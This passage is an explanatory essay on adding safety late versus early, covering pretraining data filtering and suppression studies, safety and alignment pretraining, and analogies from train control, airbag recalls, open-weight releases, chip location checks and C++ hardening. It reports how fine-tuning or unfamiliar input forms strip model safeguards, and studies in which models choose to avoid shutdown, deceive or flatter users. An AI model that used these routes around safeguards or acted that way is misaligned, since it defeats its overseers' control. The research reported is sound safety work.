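In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that refusal training acted mostly on the first few words of an answer. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* as one reason for moving safety work into pretraining. Some developers of hosted models have since added classifiers that check the whole answer, so the 2024 result describes only one of the protections a current model may have.

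### Leaving hazardous biology out

*Deep Ignorance*, led by a different O'Brien from the one who wrote about deployment corrections, describes an attempt to train a model that never learned the biology most relevant to weapons. The researchers used a language model to list 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This caught about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. A looser version passed the flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

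The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter. To represent the late approach, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. It had held up best among the late methods in an earlier comparison.

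The standard quiz on the subject gives four possible answers to each question, and a model can score 46% without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34 to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. By this measure, the filter removed only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. On a harder version of the quiz, which didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce the models' general knowledge.

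Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering until the team trained the models further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which O'Brien and colleagues put at more than ten times what the late methods could withstand. More worrying for the late methods, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of hazardous biology.

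Three hundred million tokens is still not very much, about one for every 1,800 in the original training. The team concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for a short time could probably continue for longer. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since the quiz and its accompanying collections of text cost more than $200,000 to make.

A developer also has to decide to filter the training data before pretraining begins. If it discovers after release that a model has learned material that should have been filtered out, it can only train a new one, which is a replacement rather than a retrofit. Using insensitive high explosive in a warhead has the same drawback.

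### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that the filter removed if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A model connected to a search engine could presumably get the missing facts the same way, although a person with that search engine could also read the papers.

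Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. The two methods therefore protect against different attacks, and models with both generally resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. All of the team's defences failed when testers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.

The developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness of filtering by keeping sensitive biology in a separate database and connecting that database to the model only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. That would give finer control than either training the model on the material or filtering it out.

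### Removing words, and pushing knowledge out

Deleting a whole document because of one hazardous sentence also discards its harmless text, and even a mostly hazardous article may contain useful chemistry. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models had up to 1.8 billion weights and were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

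For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than removing whole documents, and it became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The researchers also report that filtering withstood deliberate fine-tuning about ten times better than a leading method of unlearning, which is later training intended to erase knowledge.

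Filtering only withholds information. *Deep Ignorance* tried to go further by mixing false biology into the last stage of pretraining, but found no convincing benefit, and the false documents sometimes raised the models' quiz scores. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by filtering medical documents out of the training data, then using some of them to directly make the model worse at medicine while it was still learning everything else.

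In ordinary training, each step changes the weights slightly so that the model predicts the next token better. The gradient is the direction of change in which the prediction error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the wrong way on medical text. In simplified form:

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − step size × gradient on general text

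suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × step size × gradient on medical text

The multiplier *c*, which sets the strength of the suppression, was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of this training it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. The table gives these counts in millions for three model sizes, measured by number of weights.

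| Method | 113 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The second and fourth rows come closest to a direct test of timing, because both methods used the same amount of medical text on top of the same filter. In the largest model, suppression during pretraining took about fourteen times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning afterwards. This isn't a pure test of timing, because the unlearning method also works differently, steering the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random pattern. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, though less so than unlearning did at that size.

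Fine-tuning on about 2 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion that the largest model trained on, was enough to undo the strongest protection in the table. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the suppressed model also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions.

Filtering survived 300 million tokens in one study and only 100,000 in another because the studies used different tests. The first used a quiz, which requires particular facts. The second measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and a model can get better at that partly by picking up their style, which it can probably do quickly. Durability figures are therefore comparable within a study, but hardly at all between studies.

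### Teaching a model how to respond

Filtering is much less successful against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. A model doesn't need any rare facts to insult someone or to go along with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues found in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that filtering alone can make behaviour worse. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the same web data, then gave them all much the same safety training. At that stage, every model complied with few harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied after the team fine-tuned them on school maths problems.

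| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations of the danger | 33.6% |
| The above plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The late safety training had seemed to work equally well in every model until the maths problems wore it away. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worst because it had never met harmful material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this explanation applies to a model's tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance, and not to precise scientific knowledge. That would explain why filtering works for such knowledge but fails for tendencies. Rathi and Radford's results fit this, because their filtered models still learned to refuse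 medical questions, and learned it better than an unfiltered model did.

Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning tag into harmful text during pretraining. When the model writes an answer, software checks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This helps only if whoever runs the model also runs that software.

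When the team added the tag only in later training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the model tagged early. The team presents this gap as evidence for starting early, but the two models seem to have differed in more than timing. The early model was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which had lowered the rate to 20% without any tags. Tagging early may therefore account for only about half of the gap.

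A similar problem affects the whole table, because the models that did better received much more safety training as well as receiving it earlier. The team produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text for pretraining, far more than a normal round of later safety training uses.

### Starting partway through

Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, tested timing more directly. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Each model saw only safe text until then.

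Starting safety training at the beginning worked best only with the tags and the software that looks ahead for them. When the models wrote answers in the ordinary way, those that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest, and the 20% model did best after fine-tuning on maths. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety training can work, but they haven't tested this explanation.

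The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, but quantity probably wasn't all that mattered, because the earliest start did not always do best. Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppression lasted longer when it began later in pretraining. In their larger models, suppression that began early lasted almost as long and did less harm to other knowledge.

The strongest evidence that safety data can be added late in training comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied whether training a model on text about AI systems that behave badly makes the model behave badly too. Its models had 6.9 billion weights, and the unfiltered one came from the *Deep Ignorance* project. The paper tested them on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it.

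Before any post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action in 45% of the main group of scenarios. The rate was 31% for a model trained without most of the text about AI, and 9% for one trained with invented documents about well-behaved AI systems as about 1% of its data. All the models then had the same post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time.

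The team then tried adding the good examples only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training after the normal 550 billion. After post-training, that model chose badly in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. Both figures apparently come from tests without the helpful instruction in the prompt. The late version used about a tenth as many of the invented documents. A developer with an existing model could do the same by going back to a saved copy from before post-training, adding the documents and repeating the later stages. That would cost far less than pretraining again.

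These results concern choices between two written options, which is very different from observing an AI system at work. The safety examples in the post-training also dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios, a mismatch that Tice and colleagues acknowledge. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap.

### Later training that corrected bad behaviour

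Tice and colleagues pretrained one model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, and before post-training it chose the bad action 51% of the time. After the same post-training as the other models, it did better than the unfiltered model, so its bad start in pretraining didn't determine how it behaved in the end. The team suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct.

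Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, used later training to protect safe behaviour against a different kind of modification. Engineers sometimes skip some of a model's layers so that it can run on a phone or in a car. Bernstein (2025) reports in *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* that some of the skipped layers were essential for refusing dangerous requests. The team retrained LLaVA 1.5, an open model that handles pictures and text, and it then reliably refused such requests even with layers missing.

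Bernstein wrote for the university's own news site and gives no success rates. The technical paper, *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024), is narrower than the news story suggests. It covers layers of the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model to use, so it doesn't establish that the same retraining would work if engineers removed layers from the language model itself.

Still, this is closer to a true retrofit than anything else in this section, because LLaVA 1.5 was a finished model that people could already download. The researchers knew which modification to expect and trained the model to withstand it. That is easier than protecting a model against any change a stranger might make, but it may be enough for a company preparing its own model for a phone.

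### Durability in a hosted model

Resistance to deliberate retraining matters less for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, because undoing a safeguard by fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes the model. It still has some value for a hosted model, for instance if somebody steals the weights. O'Brien and colleagues add that if heavy fine-tuning fails to bring out dangerous knowledge, the developer has better evidence that the model lacks it.

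The tests with harmless data are more relevant to a hosted model, because the developer itself keeps training it. A developer might use maths problems like those of Maini and colleagues in a routine update. If an update weakens the model's refusals, the developer can repeat the safety training before releasing the new version. A safeguard that lasts only until the next update can then be good enough, provided the developer checks for the loss each time. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that such checks can miss a loss. OpenAI thought its new training might have weakened an older signal that limited flattery, yet the update had done well in all the company's usual tests.

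## Reaching every unit and every copy

A safeguard protects only the systems that have it, even if it survives every later update. Coverage is the share of units in service that have the safeguard, or the share of ways they can fail that it addresses.

Suppose a fleet of machines causes one serious accident a year, and a fix removes 90% of the risk from any machine that gets it. Owners fit it to 80% of the machines. If all the machines are equally dangerous, those with the fix now cause 0.08 accidents a year and the others still cause 0.2, so 0.28 remain. In general:

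accidents remaining = accidents before × (1 − share of risk reached × share of that risk removed)

The formula uses the share of the risk, which may differ from the share of the machines. If the fifth of the machines that nobody reached carries half the risk, those machines cause 0.5 accidents a year and the rest cause 0.05, for a total of 0.55. A perfect fix on the machines already reached would lower the total only to 0.50. Extending the original fix to half of the missing machines would lower it to about 0.33, so looking for owners makes more sense than improving the device.

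### Train control on 41 railroads

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a section of track where people are working, or run through a switch left in the wrong position. American accident investigators had recommended such technology since 1969. In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, told Congress that the cost of PTC outweighed its direct safety benefits.

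On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believed the engineer had been texting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the accident sped up a bill already before Congress, which became law five weeks after the crash. The law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install PTC on main lines with regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale.

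American railroads run trains over one another's tracks, so a locomotive has to work with the positive train control (PTC) equipment on every line it uses. The law required this but let each railroad choose its own system. Most chose one of three, according to GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors. One locates trains by satellite, while the other two use equipment on the track. Engineers generally added PTC on top of the existing signals and had to connect more than 20 major components, many of them newly invented. In GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), one large freight railroad said that 260 other railroads used its track and that it had to settle with them which ones needed the equipment.

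Partial installation therefore protects less than it seems to. If 80% of the track and 80% of the trains have PTC, and the equipped trains are spread evenly, only 64% of the traffic has PTC on both the track and the train. Small railroads also faced a choice similar to the tractor owner's, because the equipment cost about $55,000 per locomotive and some of them ran used locomotives worth $75,000.

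By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the hardware and met other conditions. PTC was running on 87% of the required miles by June 2019, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). On December 29, 2020, twelve years after the law, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was running on all 57,536 required miles, across 41 railroads.

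Investigators counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that PTC could have prevented if it had been installed sooner. In one of them, in Philadelphia in May 2015, a passenger train took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph and eight people died. Two more fatal accidents, in December 2017 and February 2018, happened on lines where crews were still installing the system.

Nobody seems to have published an official final cost for positive train control (PTC). The Association of American Railroads' *America's Railroads Meet PTC Mandate, Look to the Future* (2020) says the largest freight railroads spent nearly $11.5 billion. METRO Magazine's *Commuter rail making significant progress on PTC, study finds* (2016) reports an industry estimate of more than $3.5 billion for commuter lines. The two figures total about $15 billion, but the commuter figure is a forecast rather than actual spending, and the total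 leaves out Amtrak and the smaller freight railroads. Federal grants and loans supplied about $3.4 billion of the money.

The regulator estimated in 2009 that PTC would prevent about $90 million of accident losses a year and cost $850 million a year to maintain. It would have failed the cost test applied to American reactors by a wide margin. Estimates based on past accidents can understate losses from rare disasters, such as a chlorine tanker breaking open in a city, but the losses prevented would have to be more than nine times the estimate to cover maintenance alone, without installation.

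The 100% figure applies only to track where PTC is required, which is about two-fifths of the national network. The mandate originally covered about 70,000 miles, but railroads reduced that, partly by rerouting hazardous chemicals. The mandate also doesn't address trespassing or road crossings, which accounted for 95% of the 7,695 railway deaths in the ten years to February 2016. Of those who died, 75 were passengers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that adding sensors at crossings might save more lives than preventing collisions between trains.

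Coverage can also fall after installation. Before a 2013 derailment in Spain that killed 79 people, operators had switched off the train control system on a second set of locomotives because it wasn't working properly.

### The last owners of Takata airbags

A regulator could fine the American railroads, which were few in number, but the federal government cannot make millions of car owners take their cars in for repair.

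Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that can rupture after long exposure to heat and humidity and throw metal fragments into the car. Replacing one is a repair rather than a retrofit, but both require reaching the owners. The U.S. recall covers about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. The recall's independent monitor reported 79% completion across the ten groups of vehicles that had been under recall longest (Buretta, 2020, *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*).

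That is a high figure for old cars. In NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), the US road safety regulator calls a car's age the main reason for low completion. Its figures cover recalls in general, because manufacturers report one total for each recall and don't separate old cars from new ones:

- Owners of cars up to three years old complete about 87% of recall repairs.
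- The average for all vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 is 65.8%.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, gives a similar figure of 83% for newer cars, but only 44% for cars five to ten years old and an even lower figure for older ones.

New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer knows who bought them. Older cars change hands, and their owners tend to use independent garages. Each year, 20 to 30% of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars change. As a recall proceeds, the owners who are easy to reach come in first, leaving mostly those who are hard to reach. Buretta found that once a recall had passed 60% completion, registration records gave the wrong contact details for about half of the remaining cars.

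Even when a recall letter reaches the right address, the owner may not get the repair. Some owners thought the letters were a scam. Others thought the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would protect them. In a 2018 survey, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Honda said it had tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord that it had recalled in 2011. The car still had its old inflator when it crashed in Kentucky.

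Takata inflators get more dangerous with age, so the cars that are hardest to reach also tend to be the riskiest, as in the 0.55 example. Manufacturers responded by repairing the most dangerous groups first and trying much harder to find those owners. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a do-not-drive warning rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018, and that the rate for high-risk Hondas from 2001 to 2003 reached 96%. Technicians drove to people's homes, and state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own name, which owners trusted more. Repair rates with the state letters were two to three times those from manufacturers' notices alone.

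Some of the missing cars no longer exist. NHTSA says that up to 30% of the Takata vehicles in some older groups were unreachable, for reasons that include export, theft and scrapping without paperwork. If owners repair 70 of 100 recalled cars and scrapyards crush another 20 without recording it, 70 of the 80 cars still on the road, or about 88%, have been repaired, but the other ten can still kill someone. The American death toll rose from 18 in December 2020 to at least 28 by February 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026) reports that Chrysler's parent company told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles that month to stop driving them. Such a warning depends on the same contact details as the recall letters.

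Australia completed 99.9% of its Takata airbag recall after it refused to register cars with unrepaired airbags. NHTSA is wary of copying this because older cars more often belong to poorer households, which may have no other transport. That objection is valid, but mobile repairs and loan cars would address much of it. American law doesn't even stop most used-car dealers from selling recalled cars unrepaired.

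### One server, many versions

The developer of a hosted AI model doesn't have to track down owners, because every request goes through its servers. But a developer usually runs several versions at once. A business may have spent months testing its product on one version, and a newer one may phrase answers differently or refuse requests that the old one accepted. Such customers resist sudden changes, so developers often keep an old version available for a while after releasing its successor. If a tenth of the traffic still goes to an old version that never got the fix, the fix covers 90% of traffic, and people looking for a weaker safeguard have a reason to switch to the old version.

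A developer can avoid much of this by putting the safeguard in front of the models instead of inside one of them. One text classifier can then cover every version, while retraining and probes have to be redone for each. The developer can also set a date for shutting down the old version and, unlike the road safety regulator, enforce it directly. Customers who object can't keep the model running, but they can negotiate for more time or go to a competitor.

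### Copies that nobody can recall

The weights of an open-weight model are a file, and once people have downloaded it, each copy works without any contact with the developer. A copy may be on a company's servers, a university cluster or a laptop that is never online. The developer has no list of owners.

The number of copies of a model can also keep growing. Takata's inflators were a known total that falls as cars wear out, but a model file can be copied at any time and doesn't wear out. Users also make new models from the original by training it further, combining it with others or compressing it to run on smaller machines. These derived models may carry different names, and a fault in the original can pass into all of them. Correcting the original doesn't fix them, because each has a separate set of weights that its own maker would have to change. Nobody knows how many copies and derived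 models exist, so nobody can calculate what share of them has been corrected.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who hold the weights can also remove many of the safeguards the developer built in, sometimes cheaply. Keeping the weights private helps only until they leak. Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week somebody had put it online.

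The developer can still publish a safer successor. How much this reduces risk depends on the fault. If a model gives bad medical advice by mistake, its users want the correction, and most of those who hear of it will probably switch. If the fault is that the model helps people make weapons, the users who pose the most risk are the ones who prefer the old version. Suppose 80% of users switch, but the 20% who stay include nearly everyone with harmful intentions. By the formula above, the share of risk reached is close to zero, however safe the successor is.

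Sites that host model files can take down a dangerous model and remove the derived models they can identify. This stops casual downloads from that site and makes the model harder to find, which may help a good deal in the first hours after release. Copies on private machines remain, and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere. Legal deadlines such as those in the EU's AI Act have a similar limit, since a company that complies by publishing a corrected model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

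What remains is to protect the things a model might be used to attack. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation and divide it by when it acts. Take a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords:

- To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to collect.
- To defend against it, the company can train staff, flag suspicious messages, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
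- To remedy the harm afterwards, it can have false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't rely on what he has stolen.

These measures work against any model, including one that its developer released with no safeguards. They also work against human criminals, so money spent on them isn't wasted if the AI threat turns out smaller than feared. But Bernardi and colleagues offer them as illustrations and don't measure how well they work. Adaptation also has its own coverage problem, because every company, hospital and water utility has to install its own defences, and the slowest will probably be small organisations with old equipment. For some harms, adaptation comes too late, since open models have already produced fake sexual images of real people and images of child abuse, and better detection does little for a victim once the pictures are circulating.

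### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open release has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Bernardi and colleagues list innovation, less concentrated power and markets, and outside scrutiny. Scrutiny matters directly to safety. Because LLaVA 1.5's weights were public, researchers could retrain it to keep refusing dangerous requests with layers missing.

Developers can't recall an open model once others have copies, but this also protects users. A hospital can keep running the exact version it tested, with patient records on its own machines. No company can withdraw that version, raise its price or change its behaviour overnight. OpenAI accidentally made such a change to GPT-4o with an update that caused it to flatter users.

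Withholding weights may also only delay the danger if others will soon build the same capability. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. A delay is still useful if people use it to work on defences.

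None of this makes a release reversible, so the argument should be about which models to release and when. For most models, the worst likely misuse is limited and the benefits seem to outweigh it. If a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the developer has to find that out before anyone downloads the weights. A sensible precaution is to host a model for some months first, while faults can still be corrected for everyone, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Any filtering of the training data also has to happen before release.

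### Location checks for chips already sold

AI models run on specialized chips, which are physical objects and can't be copied like files. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there anyway. A location check would let the seller or the government find out roughly where a chip is. Like the coded switch on a nuclear weapon, it guards against unauthorized use but not against accidents.

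Software can do part of the job. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A quick reply can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but a slow one is much weaker evidence that the chip has gone abroad, because network congestion also causes delay.

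The server must also identify which chip sent a reply. This requires a secret key inside the chip and circuits that can use it to sign the reply, a process called attestation. An update can use this hardware where it exists but can't add it to a chip made without it.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built optional location software of this kind for its customers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations, and was still examining options for the older chips. Voluntary installation leaves the same gap as a safer open-weight model, because smugglers have good reason not to install the software even if honest data centres do.

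The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for export-controlled chips. As introduced, it applied to chips before their export or transfer, so it would not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre unless the owner moved it on. Some supporters also suggested broader measures, such as switching off smuggled chips remotely. Nvidia objected in August 2025, arguing that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a way to attack every chip that had one.

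## The argument that safety cannot be added afterwards

A software update can't add missing circuits to a chip that is already in use. Many engineers think late safety work usually runs into a limit like this, and that safety therefore has to be part of a design from the start. Their argument has five steps:

1. A late addition can act only where the old design gives it access.
2. Some serious failures happen elsewhere in the system.
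3. Nobody can change the design enough to prevent those failures at an acceptable cost.
4. So safety added late leaves gaps.
5. The safeguards on AI models are late additions in this sense, so they leave gaps too.

Sandia's early arming switches fit the first four steps well. Each switch blocked the current on its own wire, but a charred circuit board could carry current around the switch. Enclosing the critical parts in an exclusion region required rebuilding much of the weapon.

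A safety mechanism added afterwards can leave gaps and still be worth having. A rollover bar is worth fitting to a tractor, for example, even though the driver can still die. People who say that safety can't be added afterwards usually mean either that the gaps make the addition nearly worthless or that designing for safety early would have left far fewer of them. Each claim needs its own evidence, beyond the fact that gaps remain.

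### From shared computers to language models

Computer security specialists were making this argument more than fifty years ago, when American government agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation concluded in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) that providing security was a problem of system design. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, James Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit if its designers had not planned for security. He argued that fixing the holes testers found in existing machines gave no assurance that they had found them all. He wanted a small, thoroughly tested mechanism that would check every attempt to reach data and that no program could bypass.

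*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models. It compares safety fine-tuning, such as refusal training, with attempts to secure internet routing.

The internet consists of many separately owned networks. Each one announces which addresses it can deliver traffic to, its neighbours pass the announcement on, and traffic takes the shortest route. The routing system has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. One mistake sent traffic between American addresses through China, and a network can also claim addresses it doesn't own and discard the traffic it receives. Redesigning the system would be very expensive, which leaves the option of building a secure layer on top. Encryption in that layer can stop the wrong network from reading a message, but not from discarding it.

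Williams-King and colleagues think safety fine-tuning has similar gaps, because a model accepts far more kinds of input than the training examples can cover. They show models refusing requests in plain English, then answering the same requests in an unfamiliar form. The demonstrations are only moderately persuasive, because one of the answers was mostly nonsense and the models date from 2024, before some developers added classifiers that check the whole exchange.

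Building safety in from the start also leaves gaps, and it is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines in ordinary professional software, and 0.01 per 1,000 lines in a 400,000-line NASA program that cost about $30 million a year. By these estimates, the NASA program would have about four bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in ordinary software of the same length, but it cost about $75 per line per year, which few companies would pay for a chatbot.

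### Bounds checks for old C++

Williams-King and colleagues also use the programming language C++ as an example of failed attempts to add safety afterwards. A C++ program can read and write the computer's memory directly. If it has set aside ten places for a list and a bug makes it write to an eleventh, it may overwrite unrelated data. Attackers can sometimes use such a bug to take control of the machine. After decades of failed defences, the researchers say, the best solutions are to use a different language or to prove the code correct at great expense.

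Google had too much C++ to rewrite quickly. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company instead hardened its standard library, a set of ready-made parts, such as lists, that programmers use throughout their code. The hardened library checks that each access falls inside the list and reports an error if it doesn't, so engineers could add the check almost everywhere without rewriting the programs that used the library.

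They still took their time. They ran the hardened library in tests for over a year, which exposed hundreds of bugs, then extended it to live services over several months. Google reports these results:

- The checks reduced performance by 0.30% on average.
- They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year.
- Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30% as engineers fixed the bugs.
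- The checks disrupted one exercise in which Google's own staff attacked its systems, and would have stopped an earlier one.

These are the company's own figures, but other organisations have adopted the method. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes work with Apple on the hardened library. Herb Sutter, a C++ specialist, writes that the 2026 version of the language includes a hardened library as standard. The 2026 version also removes another class of flaw, reading variables that have no value yet, from any program that a developer recompiles.

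The checks also have gaps. About 40% of the memory flaws that attackers were known to have exploited over a decade were of the kind that bounds checks address. The hardened library catches only those that pass through its own parts, and Google's code contains around ten million pointers, which refer to memory directly (Google, 2025). If half of the relevant flaws passed through the library, to use an illustrative figure, the checks would stop about 20% of exploited memory flaws. They do much less about other kinds, such as a program using memory it has already given up.

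The C++ case supports the claim that late additions leave gaps, but not the claim that they are nearly worthless. Google's changes reduced risk by a useful amount and slowed performance by a third of a percent. This was possible because most of the code already happened to use a shared library, which was an excellent place to add protections.

### A safer language for new Android code

Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began moving new development to languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors by design. It left most of the existing code alone except for bug fixes. Google (2024) reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20% the following year.

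The number of memory flaws also fell, so their smaller share was not simply the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, gives Google's counts as 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September.

It may seem odd that risk fell so far when most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most flaws are in code that is new or recently changed. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, then:

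flaws per line = flaws per line when new × e^(−age ÷ average lifetime of a flaw)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has about one-seventh (e^(−2)) as many flaws per line as new code. A broader study of open-source software implies an average lifetime of about four years, which would make the fraction a little under a third. Once programmers stop adding new flaws, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

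The Android result supports the case for early design, since most of the gain seems to have come from building safety into new parts. Google was also hardening the old code during those years, so the new languages don't account for all of the gain. But the result also weakens the argument's third step, that engineers must either rebuild a design or leave it alone. Google changed Android's design a piece at a time, in parts it was going to write anyway. ENDS spread through the nuclear stockpile in a similar way, one weapon type after another. Unlike an old warhead, though, old code usually gets safer while it waits to be replaced, as long as someone maintains it.

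Vander Stoep also describes a memory flaw that the safer language, Rust, did not prevent. Engineers found it in an Android component written in Rust, shortly before the component's public release, when Android had about 5 million lines of Rust. The flaw was impossible to exploit because Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, leaves guard areas around large blocks. One flaw in 5 million lines is 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older languages. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, but even if there are nine more undiscovered flaws, the rate would be about 500 times lower.

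In a paper, Google says it expects high assurance of memory safety only from comprehensive adoption of languages that guarantee it. Bounds checks reduce the risk in code that will run for years before anyone replaces it, but Google doesn't regard them as a substitute for safer languages.

### The claim that late fixes cost 100 times more

The argument's third step is about cost, and people often support it with the rule that fixing a software fault late costs 100 times as much as fixing it early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or related work. Boehm had used data from large projects of the 1970s at companies such as IBM, when programmers worked with punch cards. His data showed that the cost rose much less on small projects. Later authors mostly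 repeated the claim without new evidence. One NASA paper listed nine sets of figures from "studies", but Menzies and colleagues found real project data behind only one, and four were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose programmers had logged when each fault arose, when they fixed it and how long the work took. The table shows the median time per fault in minutes.

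| Fault introduced during | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 13 |

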